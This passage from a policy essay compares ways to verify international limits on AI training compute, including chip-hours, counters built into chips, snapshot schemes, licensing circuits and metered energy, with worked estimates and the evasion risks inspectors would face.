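These percentages are rough. Meta defines its hours only as the total GPU time required to train each model, and doesn't specify whether they include fine-tuning or failed attempts. The formula also leaves out a larger share of the work for small models. Still, an H100-hour spent on the largest model apparently produced about seven times as much useful training as one spent on the smallest.

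The last row probably describes the unnamed language model whose 370,000 H100-hours the European Commission converted to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The hours, chip type and rounded parameter count all match Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*. Meta's page for the model lists 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion training tokens. With those numbers, the Commission's other formula gives 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a tenth of the figure the Commission published. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP for the same model after rounding the parameters down to one billion.

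Part of the gap may come from how Meta made this model. Meta pruned a larger network by removing some of its parameters, then trained the smaller network to imitate the outputs of two bigger models. Some of the 370,000 hours may have been spent on the network before pruning. Meta lists the time spent generating the bigger models' outputs separately, so that work probably doesn't explain the gap.

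The hardware formula puts the model well above the Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, while the design formula puts it below. For models whose developers disclosed the necessary details, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They would treat a discrepancy of more than a factor of ten as evidence that a developer had broken the rules, and this one is just under ten. But it could have arisen without any misreporting, because the Commission assumed 50% utilisation for a run that seems to have achieved far less.

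Its example of an image generator is just as sensitive to that assumption. At 50%, 200,000 hours on the older A100 chip come to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, but below 46% the total would fall under the threshold.

### Equal hours, unequal training

The main objection to chip-hours is that two developers can use the same number of them and do very different amounts of training. Across all kinds of AI work, Baker and colleagues put chip utilisation anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, hardware and software. For training language models, Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60%, which is still a threefold difference, and three of the five Meta models in the table fall below that range.

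The number of chip-hours a run needs depends heavily on utilisation. Shavit converts the operations of Google's PaLM into about 29,600 H100-days, or 710,000 H100-hours, assuming that every chip runs at full speed. The reference run, at 40% utilisation, takes almost exactly as many hours to perform only two-fifths of PaLM's operations.

Defenders of chip-hours can reply that a limit may assume efficient use. The drafters would divide the number of operations they want to prevent by the most that a chip could realistically perform in an hour. For 10^24 FLOP and 60% utilisation, that gives a cap of 468,000 H100-hours. At 100% utilisation the cap would be 281,000, and no run within it on H100s in 16-bit format could exceed 10^24 FLOP. (Other chips and number formats would need their own conversion.) A developer would gain nothing by using its chips inefficiently, and inspectors would not need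 to find out what utilisation anyone achieved.

This closes the loophole but disadvantages honest developers who use their chips less efficiently. Under the 468,000-hour cap, a developer at 40% utilisation could do 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP of training, and one at 20% only half of that. Newcomers without experienced engineers and developers with slow connections between chips would lose out. Developers who rely heavily on reinforcement learning would too, because generating text leaves much of a chip's capacity unused. In an agreement between rival states, the side with the better engineers would be allowed more training, and the two sides would probably disagree about whether that was fair.

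Baker and colleagues discuss the same problem for inspectors who compare chip-hours with declared work, and suggest two remedies. Inspectors could assume the best utilisation that similar clusters have achieved in practice, instead of a figure near the theoretical maximum. They could also help inefficient developers catch up, perhaps for a fee, since better utilisation saves money. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this help would be technology transfer, but expect the gains to be modest because training runs commonly reach about 50% utilisation already. The gains could be larger, judging by Meta's published hours, which imply 25% utilisation for Llama 3.1 70B. At that rate, the reference run would take 1.1 million H100-hours, twice as many as at 50%.

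## The case for counters built into the chips

Counters inside the chips avoid the main weakness of chip-hours because they record how much of each hour the arithmetic units spent working. NVIDIA's chips already contain such counters, and the company uses them to monitor its own clusters. But engineers designed them to help owners speed up their programs, and nobody has yet built a version whose readings a rival government would have reason to trust.

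### What the chips record

*Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026) collects 20 counters from a chip of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's. They include the running time, the bytes read from memory, the clock cycles in which the processing units were active, and the share of time in which the matrix units were working. Matrix units, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores, do the multiplications that make up nearly all of training. Owners read the counters through NVIDIA's software. The set of counters changes between generations, and Blackwell lacks one the profiler would otherwise use. A treaty based on a particular counter would therefore depend on chipmakers to keep that counter in new chips.

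Two readings are enough to estimate a chip's operations. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, calculate its utilisation as

U = A × f ÷ F

where A is the share of clock cycles in which the matrix units were working, f is the chip's average clock speed, and F is the clock speed behind the advertised peak. The clock matters because a chip slows down when it gets hot or draws too much power. On an H100, F is 1,830 megahertz, but the average in one sustained test was only 1,352. If the matrix units work in 54% of cycles at that speed, U is 40%, the value assumed for the reference run. Multiplying U by the chip's peak speed and the running time gives the number of operations.

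Pedersen and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, tested this on multiplications of known size. The raw estimate of utilisation was usually one or two percentage points too high. Chips process large tables of numbers in fixed-size tiles and pad the last tile with zeros, so they perform slightly more operations than the mathematics requires.

The team then compared the counters with the utilisation that developers' software had calculated for 608 real training jobs. The average difference was 6.2 percentage points. For jobs on 768 chips or more, it ranged from 0.3 to 4.1 points depending on job size, which is roughly 2 to 12% of the calculated operations. That is well within the 30% error the European Commission accepts.

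Some of the largest discrepancies came from mistakes in the calculated figures. For one sparse model on 288 chips, the software reported 54% utilisation and the counters 26%. The software had overestimated the size of parts of the network, which inflated the operation count about threefold. Correcting this lowered the calculated figure to 18%, so the counters still showed nearly 40% more operations than the formula. But an honest declarant using the original software would have been much further off.

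### What the count leaves out

Counters include repeated operations, so their total can be well above the calculated one. Pedersen and colleagues examined a run on a video-generating model in which the developer's software reported 26% utilisation and the counters reported 34%. The chips were repeating the forward pass to save memory, and when the software included those operations, its figure rose to 33%. A treaty that used counters would have to set its limit in operations performed. Developers short of memory would then reach the limit sooner than others training the same model.

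The matrix-unit counter also runs at the same rate whatever the number format, although an H100 performs twice as many 8-bit operations per cycle as 16-bit ones. An inspector therefore needs to learn the format from another source to convert the counter's reading into FLOP.

Work outside the matrix units is a smaller problem. Matrix multiplication accounts for 99.8% of the operations in a typical layer of a language model. A developer could try to hide training by moving the multiplications to the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, but on an H100 these perform only a sixteenth as many operations per cycle as the matrix units. Even at full speed, they would need about 4.2 million chip-hours for the reference run, six times the usual number.

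The most serious gap is that a counter doesn't show which model the chip was working on, or whether it was training a model or answering users' questions. A company could report 10^26 operations accurately but falsely attribute most of them to running its chatbot.

### Why counters are attractive anyway

A counter measures a chip's arithmetic more directly than any other instrument, so nobody has to guess the utilisation. For Meta's smallest Llama model, the hardware formula and the design formula gave estimates that differed tenfold, and counter readings could have shown which was more accurate.

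A limit on counted operations would also be fairer to inefficient developers than one on chip-hours, because they could perform as many operations as anyone else, though they would take longer. Like a limit on chip-hours, it would cover new training methods without a new formula for each.

Counters are also practical on a large scale. When NVIDIA reviewed some of its own clusters, only about 20% of the workloads reported their utilisation, because each team had to add the calculation to its own code. The counters covered the rest without any changes to the code.

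Finally, a chip could sign its readings by using a secret key stored on it to attach a code to each report. Anyone with the matching public key could then check that the report came from that chip and that nobody had altered it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the amount of compute used among the facts that hardware could report without exposing trade secrets. Inspectors could collect such reports remotely and visit a site only to check for tampering.

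### Shavit's snapshots

Much of the later work on chips that keep records for inspectors draws on Shavit's 2023 proposal. Shavit's chips would record pieces of the model itself instead of counting operations. The scheme has six steps:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls it) pauses the calculation and copies the model parameters in that chip's memory. If the owner knew the moment in advance, it could swap in another model's parameters.
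2. The copy goes into the owner's own storage. The firmware also computes a hash, a short code that in practice no other data would produce. It either stores the hash where only the firmware can write or signs it and sends it to a server the inspectors trust.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the owner's register, check them for tampering and read the hashes.
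5. The developer matches each hash to a declared run, and the two sides re-execute parts of that run to confirm that it produces the recorded parameters.
6. From the transcript, the inspectors work out how many operations the run took and whether it broke any other rule.

The scheme links a chip's work to a particular model, which a counter can't do. It also needs few snapshots. Shavit's calculations assume one per chip every ten days. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and the limit is 10^24 FLOP. By Shavit's formula, inspectors would have to examine about 7,600 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run that broke the limit within 30 days of the run's end. That figure applies only to runs of at least 2 × 10^24 FLOP, because a snapshot from the first 10^24 operations doesn't show that the run went over the limit.

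Some problems remain unsolved. The firmware has to find a program's parameters, which different programs store in different regions of memory. It also can't reliably recognise training, so Shavit would exempt some chips that do other scientific work. Inspectors could then vouch only for the chips that the owner had agreed to have monitored.

### Meters and licences

A later proposal, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), would add a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip. The processor would log its chip's operations and attach the log to every message the chip sent to another chip, so each log would also cover the operations of every chip whose results had reached it.

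The log needs a separate entry for each chip to prevent double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips passed on only a running total, the first would add the returned 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Separate entries of 2,000 and 1,000 give the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, while chips exchange gigabytes during training. The finished model would come with a signed certificate of the operations used to train it.

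A developer could cheat by saving a half-trained model and loading it later as ordinary data, so that the operations already used to train it aren't counted. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor certify all data from outside, or that the system hold back unexplained data for about three months. The Commission's rules would count failed attempts at writing synthetic training examples, but Petrie and Aarne admit that the log may miss these and other work whose results never reach another chip.

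Licensing would let a counter on the chip enforce a limit as well as measure use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design by Petrie with thousands of small circuits spread across the chip, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops the part of the chip it controls until a new signed licence arrives. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. In another design, a chip with an expired licence would slow to 1% of its normal speed.

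Whoever holds the key that signs the licences decides who may train. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a formal model of governing AI agents with metered licences, therefore calls the keyholder the governance authority. One proposal that Ansari reviews would require approval from a majority, or all, of a fixed group of governments.

None of this is ready for a treaty. Ansari's April 2026 review rates metering on the chip as "requires R&D", the third of four levels of readiness, meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari considers reusing the counters in the H100 the cheapest option but also the weakest against a dishonest owner, who can reach them through the firmware.

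Existing products offer some of the functions that built-in counters would need. According to Petrie and Aarne, the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing signed records of how a developer trained a model, using keys built into ordinary processors and AI chips. The records rely on NVIDIA's Confidential Computing, a feature that seals off a program from the machine's owner. In April 2025, NVIDIA offered it only as an early release for single servers and didn't claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

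### Whose chip and whose count

A signature proves only that somebody used the chip's key. If the owner extracts the key, the owner can sign any number. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises this problem for chips that report their location, and the problem applies equally to chips that report operations.

The firmware is another weak point. Many chips run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, but an attacker with access to the hardware can briefly disturb the voltage just as the chip checks the signature. A chip without protection against this may then accept altered firmware that reports half the true count. Shavit accepts that owners can eventually defeat a chip's defences, but expects most such attacks to leave physical damage that inspectors would find.

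An inspection for damage won't reveal a back door the manufacturer built in. Shavit warns that a chipmaker and a developer could agree on firmware that switches the logging off. In an agreement between the United States and China, Chinese inspectors reading NVIDIA chips in an American data centre would have to trust a company subject to American law. For NVIDIA chips in China, Beijing would worry instead that they might leak secrets or that Washington could disable them. American inspectors would have equally little reason to trust chips designed in China. Because a well-made back door would leave no evidence, either side could reasonably reject the other's count without finding one.

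Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with on-chip verification. To address this, Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design of the guarantee processor and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Each AI chip could also have three guarantee processors from different manufacturers that decide by majority vote. This is feasible for a small, simple processor but would be much harder for the AI chip itself, which has tens of billions of transistors and a design that its maker wants to keep secret.

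### How long secure chips would take

Estimates vary, partly because some include the years it takes for new chips to replace old ones.

| Source | Hardware | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Aarne and colleagues (2024), as reported by Ansari | Security mechanisms on new chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | New chips with stronger security | 2 to 5 years, including replacement of old chips |
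| Petrie and Aarne | Guarantee hardware built into new chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years, until older chips no longer matter for leading models |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Secure processor and enclosure added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years |

Petrie and Aarne's estimate starts when a chipmaker begins serious work, and there is little sign that any has. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that remote verification by chips was in its early stages, and they expected current technology to contain flaws that would let owners bypass monitoring. Five months later, Ansari still found no prototype. If chipmakers began at the end of 2026, Petrie and Aarne's estimated range would be 2030 to 2034.

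The MIRI draft would start without secure counters, using inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors couldn't verify. Signed readings from counters could replace some of the inspectors later.

### Chips already in use

Secure counters in new chips would not cover older chips. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. If 1% of them were H100s outside the system, they could complete the reference run in three and a half hours.

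The usual response is to fit an external device to the chips. One version could be ready in less than two years, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card, which handles the data passing between servers and can also read the AI chip's memory. Data-centre companies can make this change without the chipmaker's help, and Amazon already puts its own network cards into NVIDIA servers.

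An owner could detach an external device more easily than a circuit inside the chip, or feed it false data. The device and the chip would therefore need a shared enclosure that shows any break-in and still lets out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a cluster's data traffic from outside the chips, without any processor that both sides have to trust. *How to Catch a GPU* treats it as an open question whether external devices can cover every kind of older chip.

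A device outside the chip also doesn't count operations directly. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could read the chip's own counters, examine the programs sent to the chip, or estimate the operations from the power draw. Reading the counters means trusting the chipmaker again. The other two methods avoid that, but the inspector has to infer the count, which a counter was supposed to make unnecessary.

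## The case for metered energy

Every operation a chip performs uses energy, which has to arrive through a cable. An inspector can put a meter on that cable without relying on anything the chipmaker or the owner built. The meter works equally well on American and Chinese chips, and on chips sold years ago, so it avoids the two main obstacles to using secure counters.

Electricity meters are a mature technology. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) expect that inspectors could add them to existing data centres and secure them against tampering. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a meter that detects tampering and reports its readings remotely, but notes that such a meter can't show what the chips were computing.

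One advantage of metering energy is that a monthly total in megawatt-hours reveals nothing about a model's design or training data. Very fast measurements can reveal more. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites attacks that recovered the structure and even the parameters of neural networks from physical signals such as magnetic fields. A treaty would therefore have to limit how often the meters take readings.

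### Watching from outside

A country can learn something about a rival's electricity use without entering its data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that intelligence agencies could obtain grid records, and that satellites could look for cooling equipment and heat. Economists have similarly compared China's energy consumption with its reported growth, and the mismatch suggested that the growth figures were too high.

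Wasil and colleagues warn that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. An owner could try to avoid detection by placing the data centre inside a power plant, building it underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, or spreading the work over several small sites.

Whether grid records would reveal a forbidden run also depends on its size. At 7.8 kilowatts per eight-chip server, which is typical of heavy training, the 16,384 chips Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model would draw about 16 megawatts. A thousand H100s, enough to finish the reference run in a month, would draw about one megawatt. Grid records might well reveal the larger load, but many factories and ordinary data centres use as much as the smaller one.

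### From energy to operations

No published draft agreement appears to set its limit in units of energy. Wasil and colleagues give a FLOP threshold as their example of a limit and treat energy as evidence that someone has exceeded it. The other proposals for power monitoring use it in the same way, so inspectors would have to convert their readings into operations. Baker and colleagues give the formula

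Operations = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt

where P is the power draw in watts at time t, and E is the number of operations the chips perform per joule of energy. A watt is one joule per second. For each moment, the inspector multiplies the power by the efficiency to get operations per second, and the integral adds these up over the whole period. If the efficiency never changed, the inspector could simply multiply the total energy by E.

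To explain why it does change, Kimpson and colleagues split a chip's power into two parts:

P = r × F + P₀

Here F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation adds, and P₀ is the power that the chip and its surroundings draw regardless of the work. The energy per operation is

r = α × C × V² ÷ n

where C is the electrical capacitance of the chip's circuits, α the share of it that switches in each clock cycle, V the voltage, and n the number of operations per cycle. The owner controls or influences nearly all of these, and a power meter shows none of them separately.

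Number format has the largest effect on the energy an operation uses. On one NVIDIA A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that an operation on 32-bit numbers typically took 13.5 times as much energy as one on 8-bit integers. Energy use also depends on the values being processed, because multiplying zeros switches few transistors. Within a single format, the most demanding values took almost twice as much energy as the least demanding.

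Fetching data from a chip's main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from memory beside the arithmetic units. But in the A100 test, changing the location of the data altered the energy per operation by only 4%, because large matrix multiplications reuse each number many times. Kimpson and colleagues expect a much larger effect when a chip spends most of its time waiting for memory, as it often does when generating text.

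A faster clock raises the energy per operation only because the chip needs a higher voltage to run faster. The energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. If a chip runs 10% faster at a 10% higher voltage, the power it uses for computing rises by 33%. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that clock settings could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5, but they couldn't test this because they had no control over their machine's clock.

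Transistors also leak current when they aren't switching. The A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts while idle, depending on what it had just been doing. When utilisation is low, this fixed power draw is spread over fewer operations, so the measured energy per operation is higher.

Temperature has a smaller effect, at least in a well-cooled building. Hot chips slow down, so their speed depends on the cooling system and even the weather. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, which varied in speed by 1 to 2% with the time of day.

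### The reference run at two efficiencies

Suppose an inspector already knows that the chips are A100s working on 16-bit numbers. In the tests by Kimpson and colleagues, an operation in this format took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), including the chip's idle power. The chips would therefore need between 306 and 608 megawatt-hours for the reference run's 10^24 operations.

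If the meters on the chips showed 450 megawatt-hours, the inspector would get two quite different answers:

| Energy per operation | Operations per joule | Inferred total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 picojoules | 0.91 trillion | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 2.19 picojoules | 0.46 trillion | 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP |

One total is well above the limit in the MIRI draft, and the other is well below it. Real training would probably span a narrower range, because the tests included matrices filled with zeros. But the clock speed barely changed during the tests, and varying it would widen the range.

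Metered energy is more reliable for ruling out a large run than for measuring one. By the same figures, a site with these chips that used less than 306 megawatt-hours can't have performed 10^24 operations in 16-bit format at the tested clock speeds, whatever its owner declared. An energy cap could assume the best achievable efficiency, but it would be unfair in the same way as a chip-hour cap built on that assumption, and it would have to fall as chips improved.

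### What training servers draw

The estimate of 990 megawatt-hours for the reference run used a server's rated maximum power. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compares that rating, 10.2 kilowatts, with measurements from eight-H100 servers. The servers drew 5.9 to 7.8 kilowatts on average while training language models, 8.4 kilowatts in a stress test of all the processors at once, and 1.8 kilowatts when idle.

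With these averages, the reference run's 707,000 chip-hours would take 520 to 690 megawatt-hours at the servers, or 570 to 760 with 10% added for the building. An inspector who assumed the servers drew their rated maximum power would infer 0.58 × 10^24 to 0.77 × 10^24 FLOP from such a reading, and so would pass a run that had reached 10^24.

Newkirk and colleagues also built a statistical model that predicts a server's average power from the operations in one training step. Its average error was 11.4%, compared with 27 to 37% for estimates based on the server's rated maximum power. This is encouraging for planning a power supply, but inspectors need to infer operations from power. Power alone would hardly have distinguished two of the language models in the data, which differed 64-fold in operations per server and step, although the servers drew 7.7 and 7.8 kilowatts.

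The data also suggest that operations per joule can vary with cluster size. Sustainable Metal Cloud fine-tuned the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model to the same target on clusters of different sizes. One server used 3.4 kilowatt-hours, and eight servers used 5.4. Both runs processed the same number of examples per step, so they probably took a similar number of operations. An inspector who applied the single server's operations per joule to the eight-server run would have overestimated its operations by about 60%. With an error of that size, the reference run would be estimated at 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

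These runs lasted 30 minutes or less, so startup may account for some of the difference. Network equipment, which a single server doesn't need, also contributes.

### Where to put the meter

An inspector can meter a whole building, each server or each chip. Baker and colleagues expect smaller errors from finer measurement, since there is less energy use by other equipment to subtract, but it also requires more devices and more complicated ones.

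| Level | Equipment needed | What the inspector must subtract | Size of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | A few standard meters | Cooling, losses in the wiring, storage, network equipment and everything in the servers except the AI chips | Assuming 10% for cooling and losses when the true figure is 20% adds 9% to the estimate |
| Server | One meter per server, or 2,048 for Meta's 16,384 chips | Fans, ordinary processors, memory, network cards and power-supply losses | At least 28% of the load in one measured training run |
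| Chip | A sensor between each chip and its power supply | The chip's idle power | 63 to 96 watts on an idle A100 |

The figure of 28% comes from comparing two sources. The busiest language-model server that Newkirk and colleagues measured averaged 7.8 kilowatts. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives the rated power of each H100 chip as 700 watts, so the server's eight chips could account for at most 5.6 kilowatts of that. The same paper puts the efficiency of the power supply at 90%, so a tenth of the electricity never reaches the equipment.

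According to Baker and colleagues, metering individual chips might require a change to the server's design and could take millions of sensors worldwide. It would remove most of the subtraction but would not reduce the uncertainty about the energy per operation, which was a factor of two on the A100 even in a known format. A server meter therefore seems the best compromise. Inspectors could install one without redesigning the server, and the same meter would also count chip-hours.

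An operator could hide computation even from a perfect energy meter on the chip. Kimpson and colleagues ran the same declared work twice on an A100, first with numbers that take a lot of energy to multiply and then with numbers that take little. They used the energy saved in the second run for hidden 8-bit operations, so both runs used the same total energy. When the declared work took up 22% of the chip's capacity, the hidden work reached 41%.

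Their theoretical worst case for hidden operations is 116% of capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because an A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This bound assumes the hidden operations are multiplications by zero, which contribute nothing to training. If inspectors could rerun the declared work, observe the chip's clock and rule out such low-energy operations, the bound would fall to about 6%. However, inspectors currently have no deployable way to observe the clock from outside.

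### Telling training from other work

The most common objection to power meters is that they don't distinguish one kind of computing from another. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of how data centres affect the grid, reports that training and inference draw comparable amounts of power. Baker and colleagues expect that a meter reading might give inspectors only a "menu of options", with one operation count if the chips were training and another if they were answering questions. The chips' owner would then have to prove which they were doing.

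Training and inference differ in how their power draw changes over time. In a large training run, the chips pause together at regular intervals, often about once a second, to exchange results. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes equipment to smooth the resulting swings in power, reports that a large cluster's draw can fall by 80 to 95% within a fraction of a second. Inference has no such regular pattern because users' questions arrive at random.

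In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged that classifying a chip's activity from its power consumption was "likely difficult" against a determined state. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed both the classification and making it resistant to cheating as unsolved problems. Three studies from 2026 give more hopeful results, though none tested a real large cluster.

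*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for the training beat in a whole site's meter readings. The pace of a real run drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses the beat. The paper's detector cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in every piece, and finds the strongest path of frequencies that changes only slowly over time. It recognised at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases without a large run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, because longer averages smooth the beat away.

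The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding the run. Only large variations in the amount of work per step defeated the detector, and the best version hid up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the detector still caught 87% of such runs. In an experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, this method also required 93% more computing to reach the same result.

All the power readings in this study were simulated. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part on published measurements, but they designed the inference part themselves and haven't checked it against real readings. Other regular loads, including some large-batch inference, can also set off the detector. An owner could also install batteries that charge and discharge with each training step, so that the meter would record a steady load. Inspectors would then need a second meter between the batteries and the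 chips. The owner might have an innocent reason for installing the batteries, because swings in power draw are a problem for the grid.

Gargiulo and Kulp used real hardware, but only a single chip. They clamped a probe around the power cable of an NVIDIA H200 and took ten million readings a second. From 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of workload, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy on previously unseen models. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the chip updated the model's parameters. The probe measures only changes in current, so it couldn't also serve as an energy meter.

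Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69%. They tested the software on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training runs under three of the disguises. The fourth mixed small updates to a few added parameters into a stream of ordinary inference, and the software detected 48 to 88% of those runs. Adding a rule that looked for the drop in power raised the detection rate to at least 98%.

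*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) has the largest set of real recordings, from 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip. Its software used nine readings a second from the chip, including power, temperature and memory use, and recognised training with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy was between 43 and 87% against the hardest disguises. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that the method needs hardware that prevents tampering, because the owner's software supplies the readings. This requirement removes the main advantage of an external meter.

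Inspectors who detect a training run would still have to estimate its operations from the total energy to tell whether it is permitted, because detection doesn't show the run's size. The MIRI draft permits small training runs, and the rhythm of their power draw would set off a detector too.

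## The case for a limit in one unit checked in another

An agreement could limit operations, the best early guide to what a model can do, and let inspectors check a different quantity that is easier to measure. Arms-control treaties have often limited one thing and checked another.

Drafters can combine two units by setting a limit in each, so that exceeding either one is a violation. Or they can set a single limit and use a second quantity as evidence of whether anyone has exceeded it. Someone must then convert that evidence into the legal unit, and the parties can dispute the conversion.

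### A limit on runs and a limit on clusters

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and separately limits unregistered clusters to 16 H100-equivalents. An owner can keep two eight-chip H100 servers unregistered, but if they add a third in the same building, all three have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed the limit by accident.

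The link between the two limits is time. Scher and colleagues assume training with 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, which they call "realistic but optimistic". An H100's peak speed in that format is about 1,980 trillion FLOP/s, so each chip would perform 990 trillion useful operations a second. Sixteen chips would perform 1.58 × 10^16, and would reach 10^24 FLOP after 63 million seconds, or two years. (The earlier figure of five years assumed 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation.)

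The same calculation gives much shorter times for the draft's two lower thresholds:

| Threshold | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | New training above this needs approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of existing models above this | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on new training above this | 2 years |

The cluster limit is a strong barrier only to the largest runs. Erben and colleagues say that training a leading model usually takes two to four months, and they think it unlikely that any run will ever last more than a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds that a two-year run would be unprecedented and might be detected. But someone with two unregistered servers could break the limit on further training in less than three months. They would have many models to start from, since Scher and colleagues count between 50 and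 100 trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had openly released many of these.

The main advantage of a separate limit on clusters, compared with trying to infer operations from chips, is that inspectors can establish a violation without knowing what the chips computed or how efficiently. If they find 24 unregistered H100s in one building, the owner has already broken the agreement. The owner can't lower the count by calling some chips defective, because the draft treats broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction.

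Finding the chips is harder. The next table shows how easily Scher and colleagues think the authorities could find a cluster, and how long the cluster would take to perform 10^24 FLOP under their assumptions.

| H100s in the cluster | How hard it would be to find | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 117 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably relatively easy | 28 hours |
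| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours |

All these clusters would be illegal unless registered. The two-year delay therefore applies only to owners who obey the cluster limit while breaking the limit on runs. For everyone else, the delay depends on how large a cluster they can hide. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes that clusters of about 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably.

An owner could also spread the work over several small sites. Under the draft, chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are in machines connected at more than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on one job. Ten groups of 16 chips training one model would therefore be illegal, but inspectors couldn't tell by counting the chips at any single site. They would have to discover that the groups were working together.

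The two limits also have to change together. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could change either one immediately for thirty days, after which the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would have to approve the change. If the parties lowered the limit on runs threefold to offset a year of better training methods but left the cluster limit alone, sixteen H100 chips could reach the new limit in eight months instead of two years. Restoring the two years would require a cluster limit of five H100s, fewer than a standard server holds.

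### Two estimates from one developer

Erben and colleagues would keep a single limit and have a developer calculate the same total twice, once with the design formula and once with the hardware formula. The European Commission didn't adopt this requirement and accepts either formula.

The study's two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models, with a standard deviation of 0.68. One set of estimates accounted for about 90% of the variation in the other (R-squared = 0.897).

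That is good agreement for sorting models into size classes, but less impressive for enforcing a ban at a precise number. R-squared can easily be high when a sample includes both small and very large models, even if many individual estimates are well off. With an average of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.68, a twofold difference would not be unusual. These developers had also chosen to disclose their figures, and probably had little reason to understate them.

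Comparing the estimates still helps catch honest mistakes. A developer that counted all of a sparse model's parameters would get a design-based figure far above the hardware-based one. If it left out the text a model generates during reinforcement learning, the design-based figure would be too low. The hardware estimate normally includes all the computing, so Erben and colleagues regard it as a natural ceiling.

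Agreement between the two figures proves much less if the declarant is lying, because both can depend on the same number. Developers usually calculate MFU from 6 × P × D, so putting that MFU into the hardware formula gives 6 × P × D again. The two estimates will then agree perfectly even if the token count, D, is false.

Suppose the developer of the reference run declares 1.2 trillion tokens instead of 2.4 trillion, but truthfully reports 707,000 H100-hours. The design formula gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. The calculated MFU falls from 40% to 20%, so the hardware formula gives the same total. An inspector would see two matching totals and an MFU at the bottom of the range that Erben and colleagues consider typical.

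The second estimate adds information only if the utilisation comes from another source, such as counters in the chips or a value written into the treaty. At a fixed 50% utilisation, the hardware formula would give 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for this run, two and a half times the false total. That gap would justify questions but not an accusation, since Meta's smaller models show larger gaps without any sign of misreporting. Erben and colleagues admit that the comparison wouldn't detect fraud, because all the information comes from the developer. If a declaration is dishonest, the comparison still helps by putting more facts on record, such as the number of chips and the dates of the run, which inspectors could check against their own measurements.

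### Why averaging favours the low figure
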